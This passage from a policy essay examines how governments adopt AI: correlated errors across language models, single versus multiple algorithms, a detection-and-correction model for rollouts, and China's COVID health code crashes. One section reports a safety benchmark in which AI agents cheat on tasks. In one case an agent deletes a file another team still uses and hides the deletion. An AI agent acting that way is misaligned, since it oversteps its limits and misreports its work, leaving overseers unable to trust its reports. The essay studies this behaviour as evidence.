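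Having the same maker raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace but by only 2.2 points on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement was about 5.5 points higher when either model was one standard deviation more accurate. This could make it hard for a government to get both quality and variety, because the best models from two companies may share more mistakes than two mediocre ones.

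The comparison with chance probably overstates how similar the models are. It treats all wrong answers as equally likely, but a question may have one wrong answer that misleads almost everyone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Multiple-choice tests also differ from benefit claims, where a model may have to read a messy file and decide which facts matter.

A third experiment was closer to an administrative decision. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers used the ratings to simulate a job market. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none, and if they had all used the same model for the same job, 75% would have got none.

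Using different models therefore helped a great deal, though far less than true independence would have. Some of the 20% were probably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would have rejected. In a separate simulation, employers hired the strongest candidates when each used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

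### What a second supplier adds

An agency that wants to use one model to check another needs to know how often both fail on the same case. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between their failures. The researchers see this partial overlap as an advantage, because a combination of models could be more robust than any one of them.

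Suppose two models each get 10% of cases wrong (p = 0.1) and their failures have a correlation from the middle of that range (ρ = 0.5). Both will be wrong on p² + ρp(1 − p) = 5.5% of cases, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. The second model will therefore be right on 45 of every 100 cases the first gets wrong.

Whether staff notice those 55 mistakes depends on the kind of decision. If the models are deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit, there is only one wrong answer, so they will agree and nobody will notice the mistake. If they are calculating a payment, they may arrive at different wrong amounts, and the disagreement will alert staff. With the 60% agreement found on Helm, about 33 of the 100 mistakes would go unnoticed. A second supplier therefore helps more with decisions that have many possible answers than with yes-or-no decisions.

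*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a much higher correlation in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of events in 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. If the models' errors have equal variance, averaging the three forecasts removes only about 15% of the variance of a single model's errors, compared with two-thirds if the errors were independent.

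However, part of that correlation comes from the events themselves. If two people each say that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will match exactly on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. A benefit claim usually has a correct answer that someone could have worked out at the time, so 0.77 is probably too high for eligibility decisions.

Choosing models for their differences reduces shared errors a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers. They measured how differently two models construct their answers by testing how well a program could compress the answers together. Similar answers compress well because the program can reuse patterns from one in the other.

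They then picked the most diverse groups of five from about 500,000 possible combinations and had each group answer by majority vote. The diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. This comparison measures the gain from choosing five models for diversity, not from using five models instead of one. Tieman and Markou think the gain is modest partly because the available models are so alike.

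When the researchers required at least four of the five models to agree, the diverse groups left more questions unanswered. That could be useful for eligibility decisions, since staff could review the unanswered cases. But this review would require enough staff, and a government that adopted AI to save money may no longer employ them.

Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) advises treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or unusual case as a possible warning sign. It recommends human review, rule-based checks and models with different training histories. The cross-checking by several models in China's guidelines would offer more protection if departments combined it with one of these methods. For example, a simple program that recalculates a claimant's income can catch an arithmetic error that two language models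 share, but not an error in the payslip that all three use.

### The case for a single algorithm

Evidence that different models share their mistakes weakens one objection to using a single model, because a government may lose little by giving up variety. Hedden and Raghavan argue that the best-known objection to monoculture, that it shuts the same people out of every opportunity, fails for jobs even if separate algorithms are completely independent.

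In one example, two firms each hire one person from three candidates, A, B and C. If both firms use the same ranking, C gets no job when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. If they use separate rankings, C gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible combinations. The chance is one in three either way, because the second firm has to choose someone the first hasn't hired, so exactly one candidate always misses out.

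Critics could reply that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a particular group than ninety algorithms are. Hedden and Raghavan point out that every employer can reject a person without any of them ranking that person last. For example, someone whom ninety employers all rank second gets no job if each employer has a different favourite. Separate algorithms are safer for groups if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against one group or another, while a single algorithm is safer if none does. Neither assumption seems obviously more realistic.

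Hedden and Raghavan also count it as an advantage of a single algorithm that discrimination is easier to trace, which can save auditors a lot of work. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 1% of a system's files, an auditor needs to read about 300 of them. With a hundred unrelated systems, the auditor would have to read about 300 from each, or 30,000 in total. This advantage is of little use if the government refuses to let anyone read the files.

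A single algorithm may also be easier to manipulate, since a fraudster who finds a wording that gets false claims approved can use it everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can also study and exploit one of many algorithms. If offices used different systems, a fraud ring could look for the weakest office, but it would have to keep its claims within that office's area, which would limit the loss.

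Hedden and Raghavan find the arguments from information more persuasive. Independent assessors know different things, and a society that relies on only one of them loses what the others know. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates in which each firm had an imperfect estimate of every candidate's ability. Firms with separate estimates hired more able candidates than firms that shared one estimate of the same quality. A single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best, much as pooling did in their model of learning in hiring.

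A government could in principle build such a combined algorithm, but collecting the separate assessments first may be expensive. The simulation also assumed that the firms' errors were independent. If the assessors are today's language models, both the separate systems and the combined one would gain less.

The other argument is about exploration, which means trying options that look worse at first to learn about them. In their model of people choosing between two options, a population with one shared record can abandon the better option too early. Similarly, fraud investigators who check only the claims that a national model flags never learn what it missed, and their findings may seem to confirm that the model was right. Separate models would flag different claims, so checking those claims would reveal some of what each model missed.

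A national system can get much of this benefit by sending investigators a small random sample of unflagged claims. Hedden and Raghavan note that large online platforms already experiment deliberately, and that even modest randomness can produce enough information. An agency under pressure to report savings may still be reluctant to have staff investigate claims that look honest.

### Why benefits differ from jobs

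The reply about exclusion depends on a fixed number of places, which some public services do have. If a city has 500 vacant flats and an algorithm wrongly rejects a family, another family gets the flat. The mistake is unfair, but 500 families still get housing. Nursery places and grants with a capped budget work much the same way.

Most pensions, unemployment benefits and public health insurance schemes do not have a fixed number of places, because everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument changes in such cases, and give film awards as an example. Every awards show can honour the same actor, so if all shows used one ranking, more actors would go without a prize than if the shows used different rankings. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work and do not discuss welfare.

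But the original objection doesn't fit welfare very well either, because a claimant usually has only one office to apply to. If Ohio's system wrongly refuses someone, a better system in Oregon doesn't help unless that person moves there. Separate systems limit how many claimants a single fault can affect, but they do little to help the people it does affect.

The objection does apply when several programmes use the same model or the same record. If a shared database wrongly lists someone as dead, that person could lose a pension, housing support and health insurance in the same week, and each agency might treat the others' decisions as confirmation. Separate checks would give the person a real second chance to have the error caught.

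Breaking up the shared system is only one way to reduce this danger. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must pass through to reach an opportunity. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls them. A national benefits algorithm will always affect many people, but the government can make it less strict by letting caseworkers overrule it or accept other evidence. That helps only if caseworkers have time to use those powers and can disagree with the algorithm without risking their careers.

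### Choosing one good model

A central authority may also be able to choose a better model than separate agencies would. Results published in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan show how much this choice can matter. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often 20 models, working as agents, cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models worked through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

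Cheating here means taking a shortcut that appears to complete a task without doing it properly, such as tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. Faisal describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. In a benefits office, an agent told to clear a backlog might similarly close difficult claims without deciding them.

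The rates below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

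Suppose 90 of 100 agencies choose the model with the lowest cheating rate and ten choose the one with the highest. If the agencies give their agents equal amounts of work like Gray Swan's, the average cheating rate will be 7.0%. A central authority that gave every agency the best model would cut it to 0.8%. A few bad choices can therefore account for most of the cheating, and it doesn't seem far-fetched that ten agencies would choose badly. Google's Flash models are its faster and cheaper line, so they would appeal to an office with a small budget.

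These rates can't be used directly in the formula for correlated failure. They are shares of runs in test scenarios, and real offices may give agents more or fewer chances to cheat. Copies of one model are also more likely to cheat in the same kind of situation than all on the same day, unlike offices that fail together when a data centre goes down. Even the best model could have a very low overall rate and still mishandle one unusual type of claim in every office in the country.

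A central buyer also has to choose on the basis of safety, but it may put price, speed or politics first. America.gov uses versions of Gemini and Grok, the two families with the highest rates in the table. That doesn't show that the site is unsafe, because Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a chatbot that only gives directions has fewer opportunities to cheat than an agent. Gray Swan also published its results two months after the site opened. A small agency can now consult them as easily as a ministry can, and can act on them if its contract lets it switch models.

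## When a fast rollout teaches lessons sooner

The examples of offices that fail on the same day leave out how long a fault lasts. A fault in a national rollout affects more people but can be detected sooner, and its duration helps determine whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

### A model of detection and correction

The following simplified model uses invented numbers and does not come from the research literature. A system handles v cases a week and gets a share q of them wrong. People report a share d of the errors, and an alarm sounds after k reports. Correction then takes T weeks.

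The system makes qv errors a week, and people report dqv of them, so the detection time is k/(dqv) weeks. By then the system has made k/d errors, because it takes that many to produce k reports. It makes another qvT errors while staff correct it:

Errors before correction = k/d + qvT

The first term doesn't depend on the size of the system, while the second grows in proportion to it. Suppose the system gets 1% of cases wrong, people report 10% of the errors, and ten reports trigger the alarm. A pilot that handles 1,000 cases a week makes ten errors and receives one report a week, so detecting the fault takes ten weeks. In a national system that handles 20,000 cases a week, it takes half a week.

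| Arrangement | Cases a week | Detection time | Correction time | Errors before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in one office | 1,000 | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 300 |
| National system | 20,000 | Half a week | 20 weeks | 4,100 |
| National system, slow correction | 20,000 | Half a week | 150 weeks | 30,100 |
| National system, fast correction | 20,000 | Half a week | 1 week | 300 |
| Twenty separate offices | 1,000 each | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 6,000 |

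To do no more harm than a system in one province, a system in twenty must have its faults detected and corrected twenty times as fast. Scale automatically speeds up detection by that much, but it doesn't speed up correction, although a national scandal may bring engineers more money and attention. The national system matches the pilot's 300 errors only if staff correct it within a week. If they take 150 weeks, about as long as Robodebt continued after it drew heavy criticism, it makes a hundred times as many errors as the pilot.

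The last row shows what happens if twenty offices have the same fault and each discovers and corrects it alone. Together they make 2,000 errors before their alarms sound, compared with 100 in the national system. The centre can therefore take longer than the offices to correct the fault and still do less harm, as long as it corrects it within 29.5 weeks.

Separate offices can get much of this advantage by sharing information. If they send their complaints to one register, the tenth report arrives after half a week, and the total falls to 4,100 errors, the same as for the national system. If each office instead counts only its own complaints, the first to receive ten can warn the rest. Because reports arrive at random, the first of the twenty offices will typically reach ten in a little over five weeks, and the total will be just over 5,000 errors.

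If complaints about a national system go to twenty local offices that never compare them, the government will detect a fault no faster than twenty independent offices would. Even a unitary state may not pool what its agencies learn. The OECD cites a 2025 report by the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which found that the government had no systematic way of bringing together lessons from its AI pilots.

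The safest course in the model is for nineteen offices to wait until the first has found and corrected the fault. This limits the total to 300 errors, but the nineteen offices go 30 weeks without the system, and the model doesn't count what they lose in that time. If their caseworkers get 2% of cases wrong and the new system gets 1% wrong even with its fault, the delay causes 5,700 errors that an immediate rollout would have avoided. People may also wait longer for their payments.

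The model also leaves out faults that appear only at scale. A login server may work for 1,000 users and crash when a million arrive, and a small pilot won't reveal that. A full rollout makes such a fault obvious to everyone, but the authorities may still not fix it properly. Xi'an's health code crashed a second time within weeks of the first.

### What a clean pilot leaves open

The case for a fast rollout is strongest when the fault is rare. Suppose the system gets one case in 10,000 wrong and the other numbers stay the same. The pilot then needs 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, to collect ten reports, while the national system needs 50 weeks. If the fault then takes 20 weeks to correct, the national system makes 140 errors in total. Twenty separate offices would make about 2,040 if they kept the system long enough to find the fault.

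A pilot can miss faults that are rare relative to the number of cases it covers. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n cases without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A pilot with 1,000 correct decisions cannot rule out an error rate as high as 0.3%. In a national system with 20,000 cases a week, that rate would mean 60 errors a week, or about 3,000 a year. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, an agency needs 30,000 cases without an error. The pilot office would take 30 weeks to handle that many, and the national system would take about ten days.

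The rule holds only if someone checks every decision. If the agency relies only on complaints and people report 10% of errors, 1,000 cases without a complaint are consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. An agency can make a small pilot ten times as informative by having staff check all the cases, which is much easier with 1,000 cases than with a million.

A pilot can also include too few of the people whose cases the system is likely to get wrong. If 20 of the 1,000 claimants are seasonal workers and the system handles all 20 correctly, the error rate for seasonal workers could still be around 14%. An agency that suspects a problem with seasonal workers can recruit more of them for the pilot, but it can't do that for a group it hasn't thought of. A national rollout will include those groups anyway.

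### What a simultaneous rollout destroys

More cases don't always make it easier to tell what a system is doing. Suppose some benefits offices adopt an AI system in March, and the share of claims they refuse rises from 10% to 14%. In offices still using the old system, refusals rise from 10% to 13%, perhaps because a recession has led more ineligible people to apply. The new system probably accounts for about one percentage point of the increase.

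If every office had switched in March, officials would know only that refusals had risen by four points. Critics could blame the system for the whole increase and the minister could blame the recession, and there would be no offices still waiting to switch that could serve as a comparison group. Ten times as many claims wouldn't settle the argument, because the recession would affect all of them.

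Officials can recognise an outage without a comparison group, but they need one to recognise harms that build up slowly or have several plausible causes. Wrong rules and biased models often cause such harms.

A rollout in waves can reveal that a reform's effects differ from place to place, as a reform of county finances in China did. It let provinces bypass the prefectures and deal directly with the counties, and more than 1,100 counties joined between 2003 and 2013. The first counties to join were much richer than those that stayed out, and later waves brought in poorer ones. Wang and Yang compared how the counties' economies developed before and after they joined, and found that richer counties gained from the reform while poorer ones did worse.

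Poorer counties lost even when they joined early, so late joining alone doesn't explain the difference. Wang and Yang estimated that a national rollout would have had a net effect of about zero, with gains and losses cancelling out. If the whole country had switched at once, officials might well have concluded that the reform did nothing. The experiment ended in 2015 without becoming national policy.

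If the most capable offices adopt a system first, comparing their results with those of other offices partly measures their capability rather than the system's effect. Choosing the order at random avoids this, but ministers may find it hard to explain why a well-prepared city has to wait while an unprepared one goes ahead.

### How China learns from its pilots

China has long combined central authority with local trials. A ministry typically names a few places as "experimentation points", often runs further waves of trials, and then promotes the policies it considers successful across the country. Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, calls this "experimentation under hierarchy". Local governments supply ideas and knowledge, and the central government decides which ones become national policy. In principle, a country could find faults while trials are small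 and then use its authority to spread the corrected version quickly.

Heilmann found that the method worked well for economic reforms that could benefit political elites, such as support for new kinds of private business. It largely failed to provide social goods, which required active supervision by society and strict enforcement by central government. This matters for welfare and health systems because the people who suffer from a fault usually have little influence over the officials running the trial.

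The 2021 version of Wang and Yang's study covers 633 experiments that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. About 54% of the experiments that had ended led to national policies, so the ministries did reject many ideas. Wang and Yang accept that trials can prevent disasters, but they did not estimate how the country would have fared without any trials.

In 80.7% of the experiments, the test sites were richer on average than the places that did not take part. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to officials' political incentives. Ministries assigned about 29% more experiments to provinces where their minister had previously worked. Local leaders with good prospects of promotion took part in more experiments. Places with recent unrest were less likely to be chosen, which probably excluded some of the people most willing to complain.

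Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22% higher probability of promotion, while taking part in a failed one brought no comparable benefit. Local governments raised spending in the relevant policy area by about 5% during a trial, but Wang and Yang found no such increase elsewhere when the policy went national.

The central government sometimes mistook luck for good policy. Some counties received windfalls from land sales because interest rates changed and their terrain suited construction. If a test county's land revenue doubled in this way, the policy being tested there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Once policies spread beyond the test sites, their effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller.

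That 74% concerns economic growth, so it can't be used to adjust the error rate of an AI system. But a pilot office could produce misleading results for similar reasons. Its best caseworkers may correct the system's mistakes before any claimant sees them, and the supplier may send engineers to the pilot that it wouldn't send to other offices. In the model, the pilot would then have a lower q and a shorter T than the national system, so the ministry would underestimate the harm from a rollout.

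Competition between officials can also stop local governments from learning from each other. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced Chinese policies from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80% of new ideas began with local governments. Cities were less likely to learn from each other if their leaders had similar ages, education and careers, and so competed for the same promotions. Adoption of a policy also fell by about 40% after the politician who created it left office, apparently because some officials had been spreading their own ideas to earn credit and nobody took over when they left.

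A central order can overcome this rivalry, but Luo and colleagues found that it also does harm. After 2013, local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word, and fast compliance replaced innovation as a route to promotion. Industrial policies imposed from above suited local economies 18–22% less well. Some provinces with little wind, for example, built wind farms that could not pay for themselves. Luo and colleagues estimate that the economic costs of centralisation were more than four times its benefits.

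This ratio comes from industrial policy and could be very different for public services. A national pension rule needs less adapting to each province than an energy plan does, while a system that reads medical records or answers questions in local dialects may need more.

Local trials continue. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* draws on two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment and argues that pressure from the centre has turned experimentation from a choice into an obligation. That may produce more trials but less candid reports of them, since officials told to innovate have a reason to present the results as a success.

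### Whether American states learn from each other

Fragmented adoption preserves comparison groups and can produce more exploration if states choose different systems. But to learn from this, states have to run useful trials and pay attention to the results. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) presents a mathematical model in which states do neither reliably.

In their model, districts with different needs choose whether to experiment and which policy to try. If a district tries something that would also suit its neighbour, the neighbour can save money by waiting for the result. To discourage this, the first district chooses a policy that suits its neighbour less well. The country as a whole would learn most if the districts tried similar policies, but this makes their policies less alike.

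Andrews (2015), writing for Stanford's business school, describes Callander and Harstad's proposed remedy as a sort of tournament. States try their own policies, and the national government then makes all of them adopt the one with the best results. Because the states know they will end up with a common policy, they have more reason to run trials that are useful to others. Callander wants a "clumsy" central government that can push states in the same direction but can't dictate much.

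In the tournament, the government issues a mandate only after comparing the alternatives. If it instead orders everyone to adopt one system at the start, it still gets a common policy but loses the chance to see how the alternatives would have performed. However, a government may be reluctant to wait two years for a tournament's results when AI models change every few months.

The customised benefit systems that American states buy may also make each state's lessons less useful to the others, though states probably customise them to fit their own laws and old databases rather than to discourage free-riding.

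*Failures* (Volden, 2016) provides direct evidence that states learn from failure. It covers welfare-to-work policies in all 50 states from 1997 to 2002, the early years of a federal programme that gave states much freedom over cash welfare. Volden compared pairs of states with the same policy. A policy counted as failing if it did badly at getting recipients into work, reducing the number of people on welfare or reducing poverty. When it failed in one state, the other became much more likely to abandon it.

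States learned more often from states with similar political views. They also learned more often when their legislatures were more professional, which generally means better-paid members and more staff. Volden went further in the University of Virginia Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures*, saying that states learn from failures only if their legislatures are highly professional. If so, the states with the fewest people to check an AI system may also be the least likely to hear that it failed elsewhere.

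Learning from failure can also be slow. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026) reviews 25 years of research on how policies spread between states. It cites work by Lowry showing that policy reversals spread more slowly than the original adoptions, and evidence that policymakers look for lessons in states with similar administrative capacity. A small state may therefore dismiss a warning from California, which has a far larger bureaucracy, even if both use the same AI model.

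Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argue that states need experiments they can observe, time to learn from them, and policymakers with the right incentives and expertise. Otherwise, states may just imitate or compete with each other, and bad policies can spread as easily as good ones. AI experiments are harder to observe when a contract keeps test results secret. A tight deadline removes the time to learn, even if every state chooses its own supplier.

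A central government can help states experiment with AI without choosing the system they use. The legal scholars Wiseman and Owen argue that fear of failure and free-riding discourage states from experimenting, and that the popular image of states as laboratories obscures this. Federal agencies largely designed and ran the rigorous experiments that Wiseman and Owen highlight, in fields including farming, education and welfare. A federal agency could have several states test different AI systems on the same set of old claims and publish the results.

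### How careers keep errors hidden

All these forms of learning depend on d, the share of errors that people report. This share can be low even when nobody hides anything. A claimant who trusts the office may assume that a refusal is correct, and one who is overpaid has little reason to complain. Agencies can't easily measure d, because they would have to count the errors that nobody reported.

Careerism further lowers the share of errors reported to the ministry. Suppose claimants complain about 40% of errors, but the complaints pass through three levels of officials and each level forwards only half of those it receives. Only 5% of errors are then reported to the ministry. The system makes 200 errors before the tenth report arrives, compared with 25 if claimants could write to the ministry directly.

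A national system's size can partly make up for this. If it gets 1% of 20,000 weekly cases wrong, the ministry still receives ten reports within a week. But if it gets only one case in 10,000 wrong, the tenth report takes almost two years to arrive, compared with 12 or 13 weeks if claimants write to the ministry directly. Suppression therefore hinders detection most for rare faults, which a large rollout should be best at revealing.

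In China, the rewards for successful trials give local officials a reason to play down problems. Ministries can also avoid admitting failure. Wang and Yang note that ministries explicitly cancel few failed experiments and quietly stop expanding most of them. This saves embarrassment, but another city may later try the same experiment without knowing why the first one failed.

Elected governments have their own reasons to keep quiet about faults. A minister who admits one gives the opposition something to use at the next election, and a supplier that does so may lose its contract. A junior official may expect to be blamed for a problem that a superior created. Courts, journalists and opposition parties can bypass these people, but they usually need documents or many similar complaints to prove that a fault is systematic.

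Willingness to admit failure also depends on whether anyone has kept the evidence. PoliSciData's *How States Fail* summarises research by Sarah James on why some American states acknowledge that a juvenile justice policy has failed and others do not. James uses cases in Texas and Washington to argue that the ability to collect data is essential and distinct from the ability to analyse it. An agency that never records why caseworkers overrule an AI system won't be able to reconstruct the pattern later, even if its new director is willing to admit failure.

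Punishing bad news can also affect other parts of the model. A ministry that has promised success may dismiss the first ten reports as isolated mistakes and wait for a hundred, which raises k. Once it accepts that there is a fault, it may defend the system in public while it seeks a fix that doesn't look like backing down. That lengthens T, and in a national system every extra week does a lot of harm.

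If the central government rates all officials on speed, a mandate gives them all the same reason to hide faults. When states adopt AI separately, at least one may have a new governor who wants to expose a predecessor's mistakes, and its findings can warn the other states if they pay attention. But a central government can improve reporting everywhere at once by letting claimants complain directly to an independent body and rewarding officials who find faults. The UAE already rates its ministers on how quickly they adopt AI agents, and it could also rate them on how many serious faults they report and correct.

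## China's pandemic health codes

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese cities introduced health codes within two months. They used the codes for almost three years, long enough to show whether officials who deploy a system in a hurry fix its faults before they recur. The codes had more than 900 million users by December 2021, according to *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps* (Zhang, 2022).

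### From questionnaire to quarantine

To get a code, a resident opened a small program inside the payment app Alipay or the messaging app WeChat. The program asked for the resident's name, national ID number, address, any symptoms, and travel over the past 14 days. The system then combined the answers with official records. Zhang writes that in Hangzhou it could use a national database of close contacts, a classification of areas by risk, and location data from the three big phone companies. Other possible sources included test results and train and plane tickets.

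The result was a green, yellow or red code. Cong explains in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* that green allowed free movement, yellow meant one week of quarantine and red meant two. People in quarantine had to report their health in the app every day. A yellow code turned green after seven consecutive days of normal reports, and a red one after fourteen.

Guards at the entrances to metro stations, offices and housing compounds checked the colour of the health code on each person's phone. In some places visitors first had to scan a code posted at the door, which recorded their visit and fetched their latest status. Guards turned away people with yellow or red codes and reported them to the disease control department. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021) shows how much manual work this took. Local staff went door to door to explain the app, and one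 had to fence off an old housing estate so that residents would pass a checkpoint.

No specific law required people to register, as Cong notes, but they needed a code to buy groceries or take a bus, so using one was compulsory in practice.

A colour was an estimate of risk, not a diagnosis. *The Value of Big Data in a Pandemic* (Xiao, 2021) reports that in Zhejiang, the province that contains Hangzhou, about 90% of people had a code within 15 days, and 1.8% of the codes were yellow or red. In a province of roughly 60 million people, that is nearly a million yellow or red codes. China had confirmed about 81,000 infections nationwide by early April, so the great majority of these people were never confirmed cases.

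Contact tracing is meant to flag more people than are infected. This makes errors hard to prove, because it may still have been reasonable to quarantine someone who stays healthy for two weeks. Cong calls the colours "basically unfalsifiable", especially for anyone who doesn't know the data and assumptions behind them.

Officials promoted the codes as a product of big data, and one of Liu's interviewees believed AI had calculated his status. Cities did not publish their algorithms, but a provincial order, the Shaanxi Health Commission's *关于加强和改进陕西健康码应用的通知* (2020), refers to written rules for assigning colours, which suggests conventional software. The crashes described below could still happen to an AI system.

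### Compulsory use of incompatible systems

Hangzhou's government asked the technology company Alibaba for a health code on 6 February 2020, and the code launched between 9 and 11 February, depending on the account. Alibaba's rival Tencent launched one in Shenzhen on 9 February. More than 200 cities had similar programs within weeks. Zhang reports that all 31 provincial-level governments adopted codes within 39 days, and Liu found that almost every city had one by the end of March.

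The central government encouraged the use of health codes in places with enough technical capacity, but it didn't order it, and it let those places choose the details. Cong suggests that local leaders were trying whatever they could, and perhaps competing, after Beijing sacked two top officials in Hubei, the province where the outbreak began. Fear of dismissal may have led them to adopt the codes as quickly as a mandate would have.

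Most cities ended up with separate systems, which used different data and different methods of assessing risk. Yang, Heemsbergen and Fordyce (2021) found in *Comparative analysis of China's Health Code* that one platform could identify a person as "at risk" while another allowed the same person to move freely. One of Liu's interviewees visited four cities in April 2020 and had to register in each. She lost patience with repeating her answers and "filled some random stuff in". Having separate systems therefore inconvenienced travellers and made the data less reliable.

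Provinces began signing agreements to recognise each other's codes in late February, and in March a national platform offered ways to connect them. Cong reports that Hangzhou's head of data resources blamed the slow progress more on local governments' "calculation of self-interest" than on technical problems. Regions with established codes didn't want to replace them with the national one.

On 29 April China's standards agency published three national standards for health codes. According to TechNode, companies and agencies wrote them in 14 days, although a draft standard normally takes about two years. The standards were voluntary, and they made the central platform a directory rather than a single database. One province could look up where another held a person's information, but each region kept its own records, set its own risk levels and handled its own complaints. A yellow code could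 therefore have meant different things in neighbouring cities even if every region had followed the standards.

The Shaanxi Health Commission banned new health code systems but let existing ones, including Xi'an's, continue if they connected to the provincial platform and used common colour rules. This kept a crash in one city from disabling another city's servers, but a mistake in the common rules would have affected every city in the province.

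Zhong (2022) writes in *China’s COVID Apps* that by the end of 2020 the national government had urged localities to recognise each other's codes but let them keep their own. More than two years after the first launch, travellers still had to switch apps when they entered another province, and their test results sometimes failed to appear in the new app. Ip reported in *China to enforce nationwide health code system after public complaints* that the National Health Commission had promised to enforce mutual recognition.

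China was able to post a guard at almost every gate but failed to get its cities to share data. The 2025 AI guidelines call for counties to reuse their province's models, which looks like an attempt to avoid creating another set of disconnected local systems.

### Xi'an's two crashes

Some codes crashed within weeks of their launch. Hangzhou's went down during the morning rush on 20 February 2020, and those of Hebei province and the city of Kunming were out of service for hours a month later. Checkpoints handled the outages differently. Liu describes one person who got through by writing personal details on a paper register, while guards elsewhere refused to let anyone in.

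Xi'an, a city of about 13 million people, had more serious crashes almost two years later. On the evening of 19 December 2021, the city ordered residents to show a negative test from the past 48 hours to enter public venues, including their workplaces. Tens of thousands queued for tests that night in freezing weather, Sixth Tone reported. The code crashed the next morning, so they couldn't retrieve their results. Subway staff photographed passengers' identity cards instead, and one resident described hours-long waits to enter a station.

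Liu Jun, the head of Xi'an's data bureau, advised people not to open the health code unless necessary, although the city had just issued an order that required using it. Sixth Tone reported that the problem was resolved by the end of the day. TMTPost's *Behind the Collapse of Xi'an Covid-19 App* reports that the repair took about 24 hours.

The code crashed again on 4 January 2022, during another round of mass testing, and engineers took about two hours to restore it. Residents again couldn't see their test results, and many complained that they couldn't leave home to get tested, so the failure hampered the search for infections that the code was meant to support.

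People also needed a code to enter a hospital. The Japan Times described a widely shared video about a woman who lost her baby after a hospital kept her outside for more than two hours because she had no code showing a negative test. *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics* (Shen and Wang, 2023) attributes the delay to an expired test rather than the crash. If that is correct, a working app would not have helped her. The hospital was enforcing the testing rule, even though Chinese law requires hospitals to treat critically ill patients immediately.

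The authorities said that a firewall blocked data because traffic on 4 January had reached ten times its level before the outbreak. An unnamed security expert told TMTPost that the system's architecture was the real problem. Its developers had not originally designed the platform to display mass testing results. Another unnamed source blamed errors by Alibaba Cloud, which supplied the underlying computing services, but the company denied this.

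Xi'an had tried to fix the system between the crashes. Local officials apologised and promised better maintenance, according to Zheng in *Lockdown city Xian suspends data chief over Covid-19 tracing app failures*, and the city raised capacity to 40,000 queries a second. BestHub's *Technical Analysis and Recent Updates of Xi'an “One Code Pass” System*, a repost of online commentary, adds that the industry ministry's chief engineer visited the team on 30 and 31 December and stressed network stability.

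That capacity could have served 12 million people in 15 minutes if their requests were spread evenly and opening the code took three queries, as another post on BestHub estimates. But people arrive in rushes, and those whose page fails to load try again, which adds to the traffic. The city may also have enlarged the wrong part of the system. The commentary on BestHub suggests that all the page's images and scripts passed through one network connection, which extra database capacity would not have relieved. These are outsiders' estimates, but they are consistent with the expert's complaint about the architecture.

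Xi'an residents could also get a health code from a provincial or a national app, but only the city's app showed their test results, according to Northwest University's account of reforms that its president, Guo Lihong, proposed to the city. The other apps were therefore a poor fallback, since test results were what people most needed. Guo wanted Xi'an to share the results with both other apps, separate its own app's functions so that one failure would not bring down the rest, and keep issuing paper certificates.

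On 5 January the city's Communist Party committee suspended Liu Jun for "dereliction of duty". Other cities' data chiefs could see that a crash might end their careers, but they couldn't learn from the suspension which part of the system had failed. The suspension also gave them a reason to hide their own near misses.

### Whether other cities learned

Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu all had similar failures within eight months of Xi'an's second crash.

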